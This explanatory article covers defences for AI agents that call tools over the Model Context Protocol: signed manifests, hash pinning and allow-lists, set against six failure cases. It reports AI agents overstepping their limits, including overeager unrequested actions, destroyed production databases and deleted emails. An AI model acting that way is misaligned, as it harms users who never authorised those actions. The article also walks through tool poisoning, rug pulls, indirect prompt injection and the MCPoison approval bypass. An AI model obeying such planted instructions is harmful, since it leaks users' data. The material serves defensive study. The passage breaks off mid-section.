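# Signed tool manifests, allow-lists and human approval in AI agents: what they prevent and how unevenly they are used

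## How an agent host calls tools, and six ways a call can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function in other software that might search a database, send an email or run a command on the user's computer. The model only produces text, and the application around it turns some of that text into tool calls. Outside parties often write the tools. The model picks a tool by reading its supplier's description, so whoever controls the description has some control over the agent.

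Several controls address that risk. The application can check a cryptographic signature on a tool's description, which shows who approved the text, or store a fingerprint of the description and check later whether the text has changed. It can restrict the agent to an allow-list, which names the permitted servers, tools or commands in advance. It can also wait for a person or a second model to approve an action before carrying it out. Applications differ widely in which of these controls they implement.

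Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for every pairing of a model with a data source (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*). About a year after the launch, a single marketplace listed more than 18,000 tool servers (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*).

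### Host, client, server and model

The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat app, a code editor or a command-line agent. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or on the internet. Inside the host, a separate component called a client connects to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the code editor Visual Studio Code, which creates one client when it connects to a server from Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a second server. Many writers loosely call the whole host "the client".

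Every message between the model and a server passes through the host, which the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes responsible for security policy and user consent. Under this design, servers should receive only the context they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This isolation restricts what reaches the servers much more than what reaches the model, because the host combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry and gives the model access to all of them.

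### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has installed a calendar server with a single tool, `create_event(title, time)`. The exchange starts before the user types anything. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool, also called a manifest:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Adds an event to the user's calendar.",
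  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "time": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["title", "time"]
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the parameters and their types. A definition can also include a display title, icons and "annotations", which are hints about how the tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Huang and colleagues note that the specification does not require a host to validate the rest of the metadata.

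At this point the host can intervene for the first time, because it has received the definition but has not yet passed it to the model. If the host accepts the definition, it adds the text to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context also contains the host's own instructions and the conversation so far.

A second chance comes when the user or an administrator sets the rules before the agent begins work, deciding which servers may connect and which tools or commands may run. According to *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, some hosts, including Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, let the user switch off individual tools from a server.

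The user then types a request to book the dentist for Thursday at three. The host sends it to the model with the tool definitions, and the model proposes a call to `create_event` with the title "Dentist" and the time Thursday, 15:00. The calendar hasn't changed yet. The host can check the proposal against its rules, show it to a person or pass it to a reviewing model. This is its third and last chance to stop the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients show the inputs before sending them. Both recommendations use "should", which is weaker than "must" in a technical standard.

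If the host allows the call, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its code and returns a result, such as a line confirming the booking. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then either writes an answer for the user or proposes another call. A long task may repeat this cycle many times. Beretta and colleagues divide the cycle into ten steps. The fifth, user approval, is optional and depends on the host's design.

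A server may change its list of tools, and the specification recommends that servers advertising change notifications send them to clients that have subscribed. Model Context Protocol documentation describes these notifications as best effort and advises clients to poll as well. When notified, a client typically fetches the new list and the host updates what the model can use. The July 2026 revision, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), also dropped the protocol-level session, so each request is independent. Updating tools during use is a normal part of the protocol, so the tool definition in the model's context on Friday may differ from the one the user approved on Monday.

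### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Conventional software can keep commands apart from the data they work on. A web application can send a database its query and a customer's name separately, which prevents SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into the name field runs as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the host's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

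A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party can trick into acting on its behalf. Engineers can repair the classical kind, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the risk and limit the damage, since they cannot expect to remove the flaw.

Model developers try to mark the boundaries by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to give tool output less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags govern how a model represents text internally. The study wrapped identical passages in each of five tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the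 effect of the tag. When the classifiers were applied to a conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b, their scores depended on the style of the text, and the tags had almost no effect. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

Attacks also succeeded more often where the measured confusion was higher. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest level of confusion to 70% at the highest. Even so, crude attacks often fail. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. The models dated from 2025, and later ones may do better. But the researchers attribute much of this resistance to the models recognising familiar attacks,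 and they point to human testers who reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Tool definitions make the separation even harder because they are supposed to guide the model. An honest description explains when to call the tool and how to fill in its parameters. A host cannot simply train the model to ignore all this guidance, because the model would then use its tools badly. Microsoft (2026) therefore advises companies to review changes to a tool description as strictly as changes to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its owner wrote.

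### What the user sees

The user usually sees much less text than the model receives. A tool definition has a display title for people, a description that may run to paragraphs, and an input schema that can include more free text about each parameter. A host may show only the tool's name or a summary. Huang and colleagues found that some hosts display the description during setup but not when the tool runs. The user often doesn't see the raw results either, because the host passes them to the model and may show the user only the model's account of them.

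An approval given on this basis covers the name and the summary. It may not cover the text that steers the agent.

### Six failure cases

The calendar server can fail its user in at least six ways. The first five involve an attacker.

1. A look-alike publisher. The user means to install a well-known company's calendar server and installs an imitation with a similar name. Its definition of `create_event` may match the genuine one word for word, while every title and time goes to a stranger. MCP has no mandatory cryptographic proof of a server's identity, and trust rests on its web address or its location on the user's disk, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, observe. The specification warns that the name a server reports for itself may not be unique. If the genuine server and the imitation are both connected, the model may face two tools called `create_event` and choose the wrong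 one.

2. A definition changed after approval. The publisher is the right one and the original description was honest. Some weeks later the server returns a new description, which directs the model to copy private details from the conversation into the event title. Security researchers call a change of this sort, made after the user has approved the tool, a rug pull. Microsoft works through an example in a finance department. An update to an invoice-checking tool leaves its name and its user-facing summary alone and alters only the description. When an analyst next asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects thirty unpaid invoices and attaches a summary of them to the call. The analyst sees a normal answer. Where the host does not require fresh approval for a changed description, the new text takes effect without any review.

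3. A definition poisoned from the start. The very first description of `create_event` contains instructions to the model that have nothing to do with calendars, and the user approves the server without seeing them. This is tool poisoning, a term from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The security company demonstrated it on the code editor Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The agent read a configuration file and a private login key and sent both to the server. In a second experiment the poisoned definition made the agent misdirect emails that it sent through a different, trusted server. A poisoned tool therefore does not have to run, since its definition can act on the model as soon as it enters the context. Huang and colleagues cite a benchmark, MCPTox, that tried 1,312 malicious test cases on 20 agents. The worst-affected agent followed the hidden instructions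 72.8% of the time, and even the most cautious refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

4. An unchanged definition with changed server code behind it. The text of `create_event` stays exactly as the user approved it, but the program that runs when the call arrives now sends a copy of each event to a third party. The operator of a remote server can make that change without touching anything on the user's machine. The model need not be deceived at all: it proposes a sensible call, and the harm happens on the server. Beretta and colleagues use "rug pull" for silent changes to a tool's behaviour as well as to its description, so the term covers this case and case 2.

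5. Hostile instructions in a tool's result. The calendar server is honest, and so are its definition and code. It books the dentist and reports that the appointment overlaps with an existing invitation, whose title it quotes. A stranger sent that invitation and wrote the title as an instruction to the model. This is indirect prompt injection, the planting of instructions in content that an agent will read. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which an emailed invitation allowed attackers to locate the target, extract data and turn on a boiler. In an incident that Shen and colleagues describe, malicious files in public code repositories led a developer's assistant to take data out of private ones. Tool poisoning is a special form of the same attack, but its author has to control the tool's definition. A hostile result can come from anybody able to put text where the tool will fetch it.

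6. An overeager action with a legitimate tool. Nobody is attacking. The user asked for one appointment, and the agent books it, then blocks out travel time on either side and adds a check-up six months later. The user authorised none of the extra events. Here they are a nuisance; with a tool that deletes things, the same tendency can be ruinous.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for case 6. An action is overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys. Actions the agent considered but did not take don't count. An agent can finish the task perfectly and still be overeager. The paper cites two losses of production data. In 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed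 more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent in Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with its backup.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws milder examples from an internal incident log. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes too far, from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Many of those mistakes would also count as overeager under Qu and colleagues' test, which depends on whether the action was authorised, regardless of why the agent took it.

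How often this happens depends heavily on what the user spells out. Qu and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and 0.0% with it. Real users seldom write such statements, so the 17.1% figure is more relevant to ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across its agents and models. Its scenarios were designed to draw the behaviour out, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower.

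### Where each control acts

Signature checks and pinning act when the host loads a tool definition. Pinning means storing the fingerprint of an approved definition and refusing or re-reviewing the definition if its fingerprint changes. The user or administrator defines the allow-list when setting the rules, and the host applies it when deciding which servers and tools to load and again when the model proposes a call. Per-action approval and the automated reviewer both act between the proposed call and the `tools/call` message. A result enters the context only after its call has passed all these checks, and the host treats any further call the model proposes because of that result as a new call.

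## The case for signing and pinning tool definitions

A host that checks a tool definition when loading it can reject the definition before the model reads it. This is the first argument for signing and pinning, because models rarely refuse a poisoned definition once they have read it. Comparing fingerprints doesn't require the model's judgement or the user's attention, and it produces the same result every time. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, calls reliance on the model to notice hostile tools "a brittle, non-deterministic boundary".

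Encrypted connections and logins confirm only that the host has reached the right server. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, an article proposing a signing scheme called CTMS, points out that an intruder who has taken over that server passes the same checks and can rewrite its tool descriptions. Browser extensions and the package registries npm and PyPI have faced the same problem. They grew quickly because they were open to everyone, and Gaire and colleagues recount that malicious packages later forced their operators to adopt stronger signing and verify publishers.

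Verification also makes review worth doing. Someone has to read a definition closely to judge whether it is honest, and nobody will do that on every connection when a host may load hundreds of tools. If the host stores a fingerprint of the approved text, it can detect later changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, so one careful review is enough until the text changes.

### How a host verifies a definition

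The fingerprint is a hash, a short value calculated from a string of bytes. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different hash.

That sensitivity causes trouble for MCP tool definitions because they are written in JSON, and two programs can write the same JSON object differently. One may put `name` before `description` and the other after it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. If the publisher and the host each hashed their own version, an unaltered definition would fail the check.

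Both sides therefore first convert the definition to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. The signing schemes here mostly use the method in the RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, an informational document and not an official internet standard. JCS sorts the keys of every object, removes the spaces between elements and prescribes one way to write each number. The calendar tool's definition becomes a single line:

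```json
{"description":"Adds an event to the user's calendar.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"time":{"type":"string"},"title":{"type":"string"}},"required":["title","time"],"type":"object"},"name":"create_event"}
```

The `time` property now comes before `title`. The list of required parameters keeps its order because JCS does not reorder lists. Metere's scheme sorts lists as well, so it would produce different bytes, and a different hash, for the same object.

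To pin a tool definition, the host only needs to hash it when the user approves the tool, store the hash, and recompute it whenever the server sends the definition again.

A signature adds evidence of who approved the text. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and distributes the public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Under *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft for a command-line program called Assay, the publisher signs the canonical text together with a label marking it as a tool definition, so that nobody can reuse a signature made for another kind of document. The publisher then attaches a block containing the signature, the hash and an identifier for the key.

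A small error in such a format can make verification fail. The signed bytes include the length of the label, which the draft gives as 35 bytes in one place and 38 in another. The correct length is 35, and a host that used 38 would reject every genuine signature.

Suppose the calendar server now sends a description with its one sentence changed to "Adds an event to the user's calendar and emails a confirmation." The host works through these checks:

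1. It removes the signature block, puts the rest into canonical form and hashes it. The new words have changed the hash, which no longer matches the one in the block, so the host refuses the tool.
2. If whoever changed the sentence also updated the hash in the block, the two match. The host then checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The signature belongs to the old text, and the check fails.
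3. If they signed the new text with a key of their own, the signature is valid. The host looks for that key in its list of trusted keys, doesn't find it, and refuses the tool.

The host must get its list of trusted keys from a source other than the tool definition. The Assay format allows a publisher to include the public key for testing, but a host that trusted an included key would accept anyone's signature. The host must also refuse unsigned tools. The draft leaves this to a setting, `require_signed`, and unsigned definitions pass when it is off.

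None of these checks examines what a tool definition means, so an honest publisher's spelling correction changes the hash as completely as an attacker's edit does. In the demonstration in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, a subtle edit changed the start of a tool's hash from `e6a93f2d` to `8917d790`.

### Which fields each design covers, and whose keys it trusts

A signature protects only the fields it covers, and a server can change the others without invalidating it. The main proposals cover quite different sets of fields.

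Plain pinning covers whatever the host chooses to hash. Sharif describes a "pin store", where the host uses the server's address and the tool's name to look up the hash it last accepted for that tool. Developers can also write the hashes to a lock file kept with the project's code, so that everyone on the team works from the same approved definitions and a changed hash appears in code review like any other edit. Pinning needs no keys and no cooperation from the publisher, so a host can adopt it alone, but it can't show who wrote a definition.

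*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The publisher signs the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new version with a new signature. The host verifies the signature and compares the definition with the version the user last approved. It asks the user to approve the tool again if the version is newer or if the content has changed under the same version number. The host can get the publisher's public key from the application's maker, from a registry or through a certificate system.

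A second form of ETDI adds OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access. An identity provider issues a signed token for each tool, and the host trusts a few such providers without needing to know every publisher. The paper's examples of token contents are the tool's identifier, version and permissions. They don't include a hash of the description, so the host would still need the stored hash, because checking only the token could miss a description that changed while the version number stayed the same.

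Sharif's internet-draft, MCPS, revised in August 2026, adds a signature to every message between host and server and lets authors sign tool definitions separately. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual, and in March 2026 the IETF's records listed no publication stream for it. The draft's summary describes signatures over "the full tool object", but the signing procedure covers only four fields: the name, the description, the input schema and the author's web address, which is optional. The tool signature does not cover the display title, output schema or annotations.

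The omission matters most for annotations, because one of them marks a tool as read-only, and a host may relax its checks on tools marked that way. MCP's rule against relying on annotations exempts trusted servers, and a host is likely to trust a server whose tools have valid signatures. Under MCPS, such a server could add the read-only mark to a tool that deletes things, and the tool's signature would still be valid. The signature on the surrounding message wouldn't help either, since the server creates a new one each time.

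CTMS covers seven fields: the name, title, description, input schema, output schema, annotations and execution constraints. If a schema refers to text defined elsewhere, the software copies that text in before hashing, so the hash covers it too. Publishers log in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, instead of keeping a long-term key. The signing service Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate tied to that identity and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.

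Metere's attested server admission was published in May 2026 and already runs in an agent platform called Enclawed. The server publishes a signed document that gives its identity, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data it may handle, but the scheme does not sign any tool text. The host checks the document against keys that its operator has chosen and locked at start-up. It also keeps its own list of the tools the agent may use on that server and refuses calls to any others. In tests with inputs from a language model, the host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that differed from the approved ones and all 14,378 forged documents.

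Those tests concern names and forgeries, so a server that keeps the name `create_event` but rewrites the tool's description passes both checks. Metere acknowledges this and leaves changes after admission to a separate monitoring program that would compare each tool with an earlier record.

| Design | What the hash or signature covers | What can change unnoticed | Whose approval the host relies on |
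|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pinning | Whatever the host hashes | Any field left out of the hash | The user or team that accepted the hash |
| Bhatt and colleagues (ETDI) | Name, description, both schemas, version, permissions; optionally a hash of the interface behind the tool | Title and annotations, which are not among the listed fields | The publisher's key, or an identity provider's |
| *Tool Signing Specification v1* | The whole definition apart from the signature block | The signing date | Keys listed in the host's policy file |
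| *Tool Metadata Poisoning* (CTMS) | Name, title, description, both schemas, annotations, execution constraints | Icons | The publisher's login, through Sigstore |
| Sharif (MCPS) | Name, description, input schema, author's web address | Title, output schema, annotations, signing date | The author's key, which a "trust authority" vouches for |
| Metere (attested admission) | Server identity, publisher, version, data sensitivity, permitted web hosts | All tool text | Keys chosen by the host's operator |

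### MCPoison: approval tied to a name

A flaw in the code editor Cursor shows the risk of recording that a user approved a tool server without recording the command they approved. Cursor reads its list of MCP servers from a file that can be part of a shared project. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server. In 2025, Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it tied this approval only to the name. If someone later changed the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking every time the user opened the project. A colleague with write access could therefore add a harmless command, wait for the user to approve it, and then replace it with any other.

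The researchers, from the security company Check Point, named the flaw MCPoison. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), a record in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. Bhatt and colleagues had described the general weakness in June, a month before Check Point reported this case to Cursor on 16 July. Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July, but the release notes didn't mention the flaw. Check Point found in tests that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. Canonicalisation would relax that rule slightly, because it ignores spaces between JSON elements but keeps those inside a command.

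Pinning tool definitions wouldn't have stopped MCPoison. The host has to start a local server before it can request the server's tool definitions, so a hostile launch command has already run by the time any definition arrives. A host that pins definitions therefore needs to pin the launch command too. For both, the host can look up an earlier approval by name as long as it then compares the content, as Sharif's pin store does.

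### Signing against the six cases

A look-alike publisher (case 1) can copy the genuine definition of `create_event` and its signature word for word, and the signature remains valid because the text is the same. The signature exposes the imitation only if it also ties the definition to the server allowed to supply it. MCPS does this by including the author's web address, which the host compares with the address it has connected to, but authors can leave the field empty. Metere's own testing found the same weakness in an earlier version of the Enclawed software. The current version checks a signed list of permitted web hosts, but a document without such a list still works from any host.

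The imitator may also sign the tool with its own key and serve it from its own address. Every check then succeeds unless the host already knows which key belongs to the real company. An employer that gives its staff a short list of publishers' keys gets good protection from signing. Someone browsing a marketplace gets much less protection, because two calendar servers can both have valid signatures and the user still has to work out which is the company's own.

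When a definition changes (case 2), the defence that works depends on who changed it. An intruder who breaks into the server without the publisher's private key can't sign the new text, so the signature check stops the attack. But the publisher, or a new owner who bought the project along with its keys, can sign a malicious change, and a host that checked only the signature would let this rug pull through. Pinning catches it because the host compares the new text with the text the user approved, whoever signed it. Somebody still has to decide whether the new text is acceptable, and they can do that sensibly only if the host shows them the old and new wording, rather than just a notice that `create_event` has changed.

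If the publisher signs a poisoned description from the start (case 3), the signature is valid, and a host that pins the description on first contact pins the poisoned version. Sharif warns implementers against treating a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. An attacker who gets into the publisher's build system before signing achieves the same result, and a signed description can still influence how the model uses other tools, as *Tool Metadata Poisoning* acknowledges. When Bhatt and colleagues say that ETDI thwarts "tool poisoning", they mean a tool that impersonates a trusted one (case 1).

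Supporters reply that signing makes publishers accountable. A signature is evidence that the key's holder approved exactly this text, and if it is recorded in a public log, the publisher can't quietly withdraw it later. How much this deters abuse depends on what the publisher could lose. An established company risks its reputation and customers, while someone who signs a poisoned tool from a throwaway account can simply open another. MCPS gives its lowest trust level to keys that nobody else has vouched for, and the top two of its five levels require proof that the publisher controls its web address. An attacker can meet that requirement by registering an address.

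Reviewing a definition before signing it is the better answer to case 3. A company other than the publisher can do this by reading an outside tool's definition, signing the approved text with its own key, and configuring its hosts to trust only that key. Every employee's machine then accepts only definitions that someone has checked for hidden instructions. The protection depends on how well the reviewer spots them. A reviewer would probably notice a crude instruction to send data to a strange address, but *Tool Metadata Poisoning* gives an example in which a single added sentence looks like an improvement to the search results and exposes confidential documents.

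In case 4, the server's code changes but the definition stays the same, so checking the definition doesn't reveal the change. Bhatt and colleagues give an example of this kind of rug pull, in which a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version but begins to upload financial documents. They propose adding a hash of the tool's interface contract, which specifies the requests the tool accepts and the responses it returns, to the signed definition. The hash would expose a change to the contract, but the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing its contract. The hash also comes from the publisher, who is the party the user needs protection from.

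A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same, even without an attacker. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers, repeating them eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave responses that differed from those recorded earlier, even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. Three of the seven changed after the same version was reinstalled. A release with a fixed version number may still depend on other packages and online services that change independently.

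When the server runs on the user's own machine, the host can verify the program as well as the description. It checks a signature or hash of the whole package, so the operator cannot replace the code unnoticed. With a remote server, the host receives only responses, so it has no program to hash.

Signed code can still be malicious. The XZ backdoor, an attack on a widely used compression library, arrived in releases that a maintainer had signed. To measure how much signing helps in that situation, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built signed tools that did their advertised work while secretly leaking data. They ran the tools under a host that checked each release against the publisher's pinned key. The three variants that were active in that setting each leaked data in all three of their trials. For local servers, then, signing the code prevents substitution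 after approval, but it can't help if the code was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

Aun and colleagues conclude that a host should limit the data each tool receives, regardless of the tool's signature. Their prototype, which applies such limits, leaked nothing in 153 attack runs. Chen and colleagues' system instead records a trusted tool's responses and compares later ones with them, which reduced the number of tasks affected by a substituted tool from 15 to 9 out of 16. It can't detect a calendar server that returns the usual confirmation but also sends a copy of the event elsewhere.

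Signing cannot prevent cases 5 and 6. The hostile invitation title reaches the model in a tool's result, after the host has verified the tool's definition. The overeager agent books its extra appointments through a legitimate tool with a valid signature.

### First use, stolen keys and old versions

The first time a host uses a tool, it has no pinned hash to compare with the tool's definition. Under MCPS the host then stores whatever hash it receives, a practice known as trust on first use. If the server was hostile at that point, the host will pin the hostile definition and reject a later correction. Each new computer carries the same risk unless its owner copies the pins across. A lock file limits this risk to one first use per project, at a time when a reviewer is likely to be checking. Signatures help if the host already trusts the publisher's key, but the host must have obtained the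 right key earlier.

Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign as that publisher until hosts stop accepting the key. *Tool Signing Specification v1* has no central way to withdraw a key, so each organisation has to delete it from its own policy file. Metere's design lets a key expire on a set date and lists online revocation as future work. ETDI's OAuth form leaves revocation to the identity provider, which can cancel a publisher's credentials for every host that consults it.

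MCPS has the most detailed rules for revoking credentials. The trust authority, a service that vouches for authors' keys, publishes a signed list of withdrawn credentials. Any organisation may run its own trust authority. Hosts refresh the list every five minutes by default and refuse the connection if they can't reach the service and have no recent copy. They must find the list's address independently of the server they are checking, since a server with a stolen key could otherwise direct them to a false list. But these checks are compulsory only at the highest trust level. One level down, hosts must demand signed tools but don't check for revocation by default, so a stolen key keeps working there until the credential expires. Theft of the trust authority's own key would be worse, because the thief could vouch for any number of false publishers, an outcome Sharif calls "catastrophic".

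CTMS avoids long-lived keys, so an attacker would target the publisher's login instead. The public log would record any signature made with a stolen login, and a publisher who watches the log for unfamiliar entries could spot it.

An old signature also remains valid after the publisher replaces the text it covers. Suppose the first version of `create_event` had a vague description that led the model to put private details into event titles, and the publisher corrected this in the second version. A compromised server could return to the first version with its valid signature. The Assay draft and MCPS both include a signing date but leave it outside the signature, so a server could change the date without invalidating the signature. MCPS also numbers and dates its messages to prevent replay, but a server can put an old definition into a new message.

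A host that has pinned the second version will detect the switch because the hash differs, but the hash doesn't show which version is newer. ETDI makes this clear because the version number is part of the signed text and the host stores the last one it approved. Bhatt and colleagues leave the response to local policy, which may allow, warn about or block an older version. A host using the tool for the first time has no record to check. Some package systems solve this with a separate signed statement of which release is current, and Aun and colleagues describe tool publishers using the same method.

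The most routine burden is approving legitimate updates. Publishers often fix mistakes and add parameters, and under ETDI each new version triggers another approval prompt. Bhatt and colleagues list this as a difficulty of their design, along with managing keys and the delay from verification. Frequent prompts also make users less attentive. The host could avoid most of them by accepting any update with the publisher's signature, but it would then accept a rug pull by the publisher.

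In one passage, Bhatt and colleagues seem to favor a compromise that requires fresh approval only for "security-relevant" changes, such as new permissions or a new schema. Users would no longer have to approve spelling corrections. But the rug pull in Microsoft's finance example changed only the description, so a host following this rule would have allowed it. MCPS is stricter at its two highest trust levels, where it refuses a changed tool by default without asking the user. The calendar then stops working until somebody reviews the new text and approves its hash.

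## The case for allow-lists of tools and commands

An allow-list limits what the model can do after it reads a hostile calendar invitation or misjudges what the user wants, because the host checks every proposed call against rules written before the agent started work. Signatures and pins don't provide this limit, since they only control which tool definitions reach the model.

The host's ordinary code checks each call against the allow-list, so the model's judgment of the call doesn't affect the result. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or project file affect only what the model tries to do. Even an attacker who has completely misled the model can make only the calls the rules allow, and the host checks every call the same way, no matter how many it has already checked that day.

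Instructions alone have not always stopped agents from destroying data. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident, apparently the loss of PocketOS's database, in which the agent's system prompt prohibited destructive operations. Another agent deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) regards written instructions as advice and permission rules as a control. Soldani thinks people most often lose control of an agent because they confuse instructions with permission rules, or permission rules with stronger forms of isolation.

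### What a rule can name

| Level | Example of a rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Connect only to the company's calendar server | Every tool on that server, including later additions |
| Tool | Run `create_event` | Any title and any time |
| Argument | Run `create_event` only for times in working hours | The wording of the title |
| Command pattern | Run commands that begin with `npm test`, which starts a project's tests | Whatever the test scripts do |
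| Path | Read files in the project folder | Where the contents go next |
| Network destination | Connect only to the calendar service's address | Anything sent to that address |

A host may offer fewer of these levels for outside tools than for its own. In Claude Code, users can restrict the built-in shell by command pattern, the file tools by path and the web tool by domain. For a tool on an MCP server, an allow rule can specify only the tool's name, and the program skips any rule in a settings file that adds a condition. A user can therefore allow `create_event`, but can't allow it only for certain times. Li and colleagues describe the same loss of precision in Cursor.

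### Which rule wins

Suppose the calendar server has grown and now offers `share_calendar` and `delete_event` as well. The user writes three rules, shown here in a simplified notation where the asterisk stands for every tool on the server:

```
deny   calendar.delete_event
ask    calendar.share_calendar
allow  calendar.*
```

Claude Code looks at deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Three calls would go as follows:

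1. `create_event("Dentist", "Thursday 15:00")` matches neither of the first two rules. It matches the third, and the host runs it without a prompt.
2. `share_calendar("accounts@example.com")` matches both the ask rule and the allow rule. The ask rule comes first, so the host waits for the user.
3. `delete_event("Dentist")` matches the deny rule and the host refuses it. The user can't make an exception by adding a narrower allow rule. Because this rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code would also remove the tool from the model's context, and the model would normally never propose the call.

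The order varies between hosts. In *Permissions*, the software company Docker documents an order of deny, allow, ask for its agent software. Under that order, the second call would match the allow rule first and run without a prompt. A team that moved these three rules from one host to the other could lose a safeguard without noticing.

If the agent proposes to send an email, none of the three rules matches. A default-deny host refuses the call and a default-allow host runs it, while many settings have the host ask the user. In Claude Code and in Docker's software, the outcome depends on the mode the user has chosen for the session. Forgetting a rule inconveniences the user slightly under default-deny, but lets an unreviewed action through under default-allow. The author of default-allow rules therefore has to foresee every dangerous call, including calls to tools that a server adds later.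 The rule `calendar.*` has some of the same weakness, since it would cover any new calendar tool automatically. Listing the tools one by one avoids this.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that project files can contain rules written by teammates or whoever sent the project. A stranger could therefore use a project to let commands run without approval on the machine of anyone who opens it. A host can ignore such rules until the user trusts the folder, but people who relied on them must then approve each command until they write their own. Companies can put their rules in managed settings, which individual users can't override.

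### Rules that examine the arguments

A rule that allows `create_event` permits the call whether the event is a dentist's appointment or has a customer's bank details in its title. Two research systems are designed to tell such calls apart.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a named tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For a request to schedule a dentist appointment, a rule might allow `create_event` only with the title "Dentist" and the time Thursday, 15:00. When the agent proposes a call, Progent finds the rules for that tool and applies those that forbid before those that allow. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and returns an explanation so that the agent can try another way.

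Nobody would write rules this narrow by hand for every request. A language model drafts them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. That isn't always enough information. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the necessary tools become clear only once the agent has opened the email. The model can therefore propose new rules as results arrive, but a hostile email could also prompt it to propose them. Progent deals with this by comparing the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

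A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula holds, makes this check. Any proposal that would allow even one new call needs approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads while doing banking, travel and office tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. They ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Attacks on stronger models succeeded less often even without Progent, which reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.

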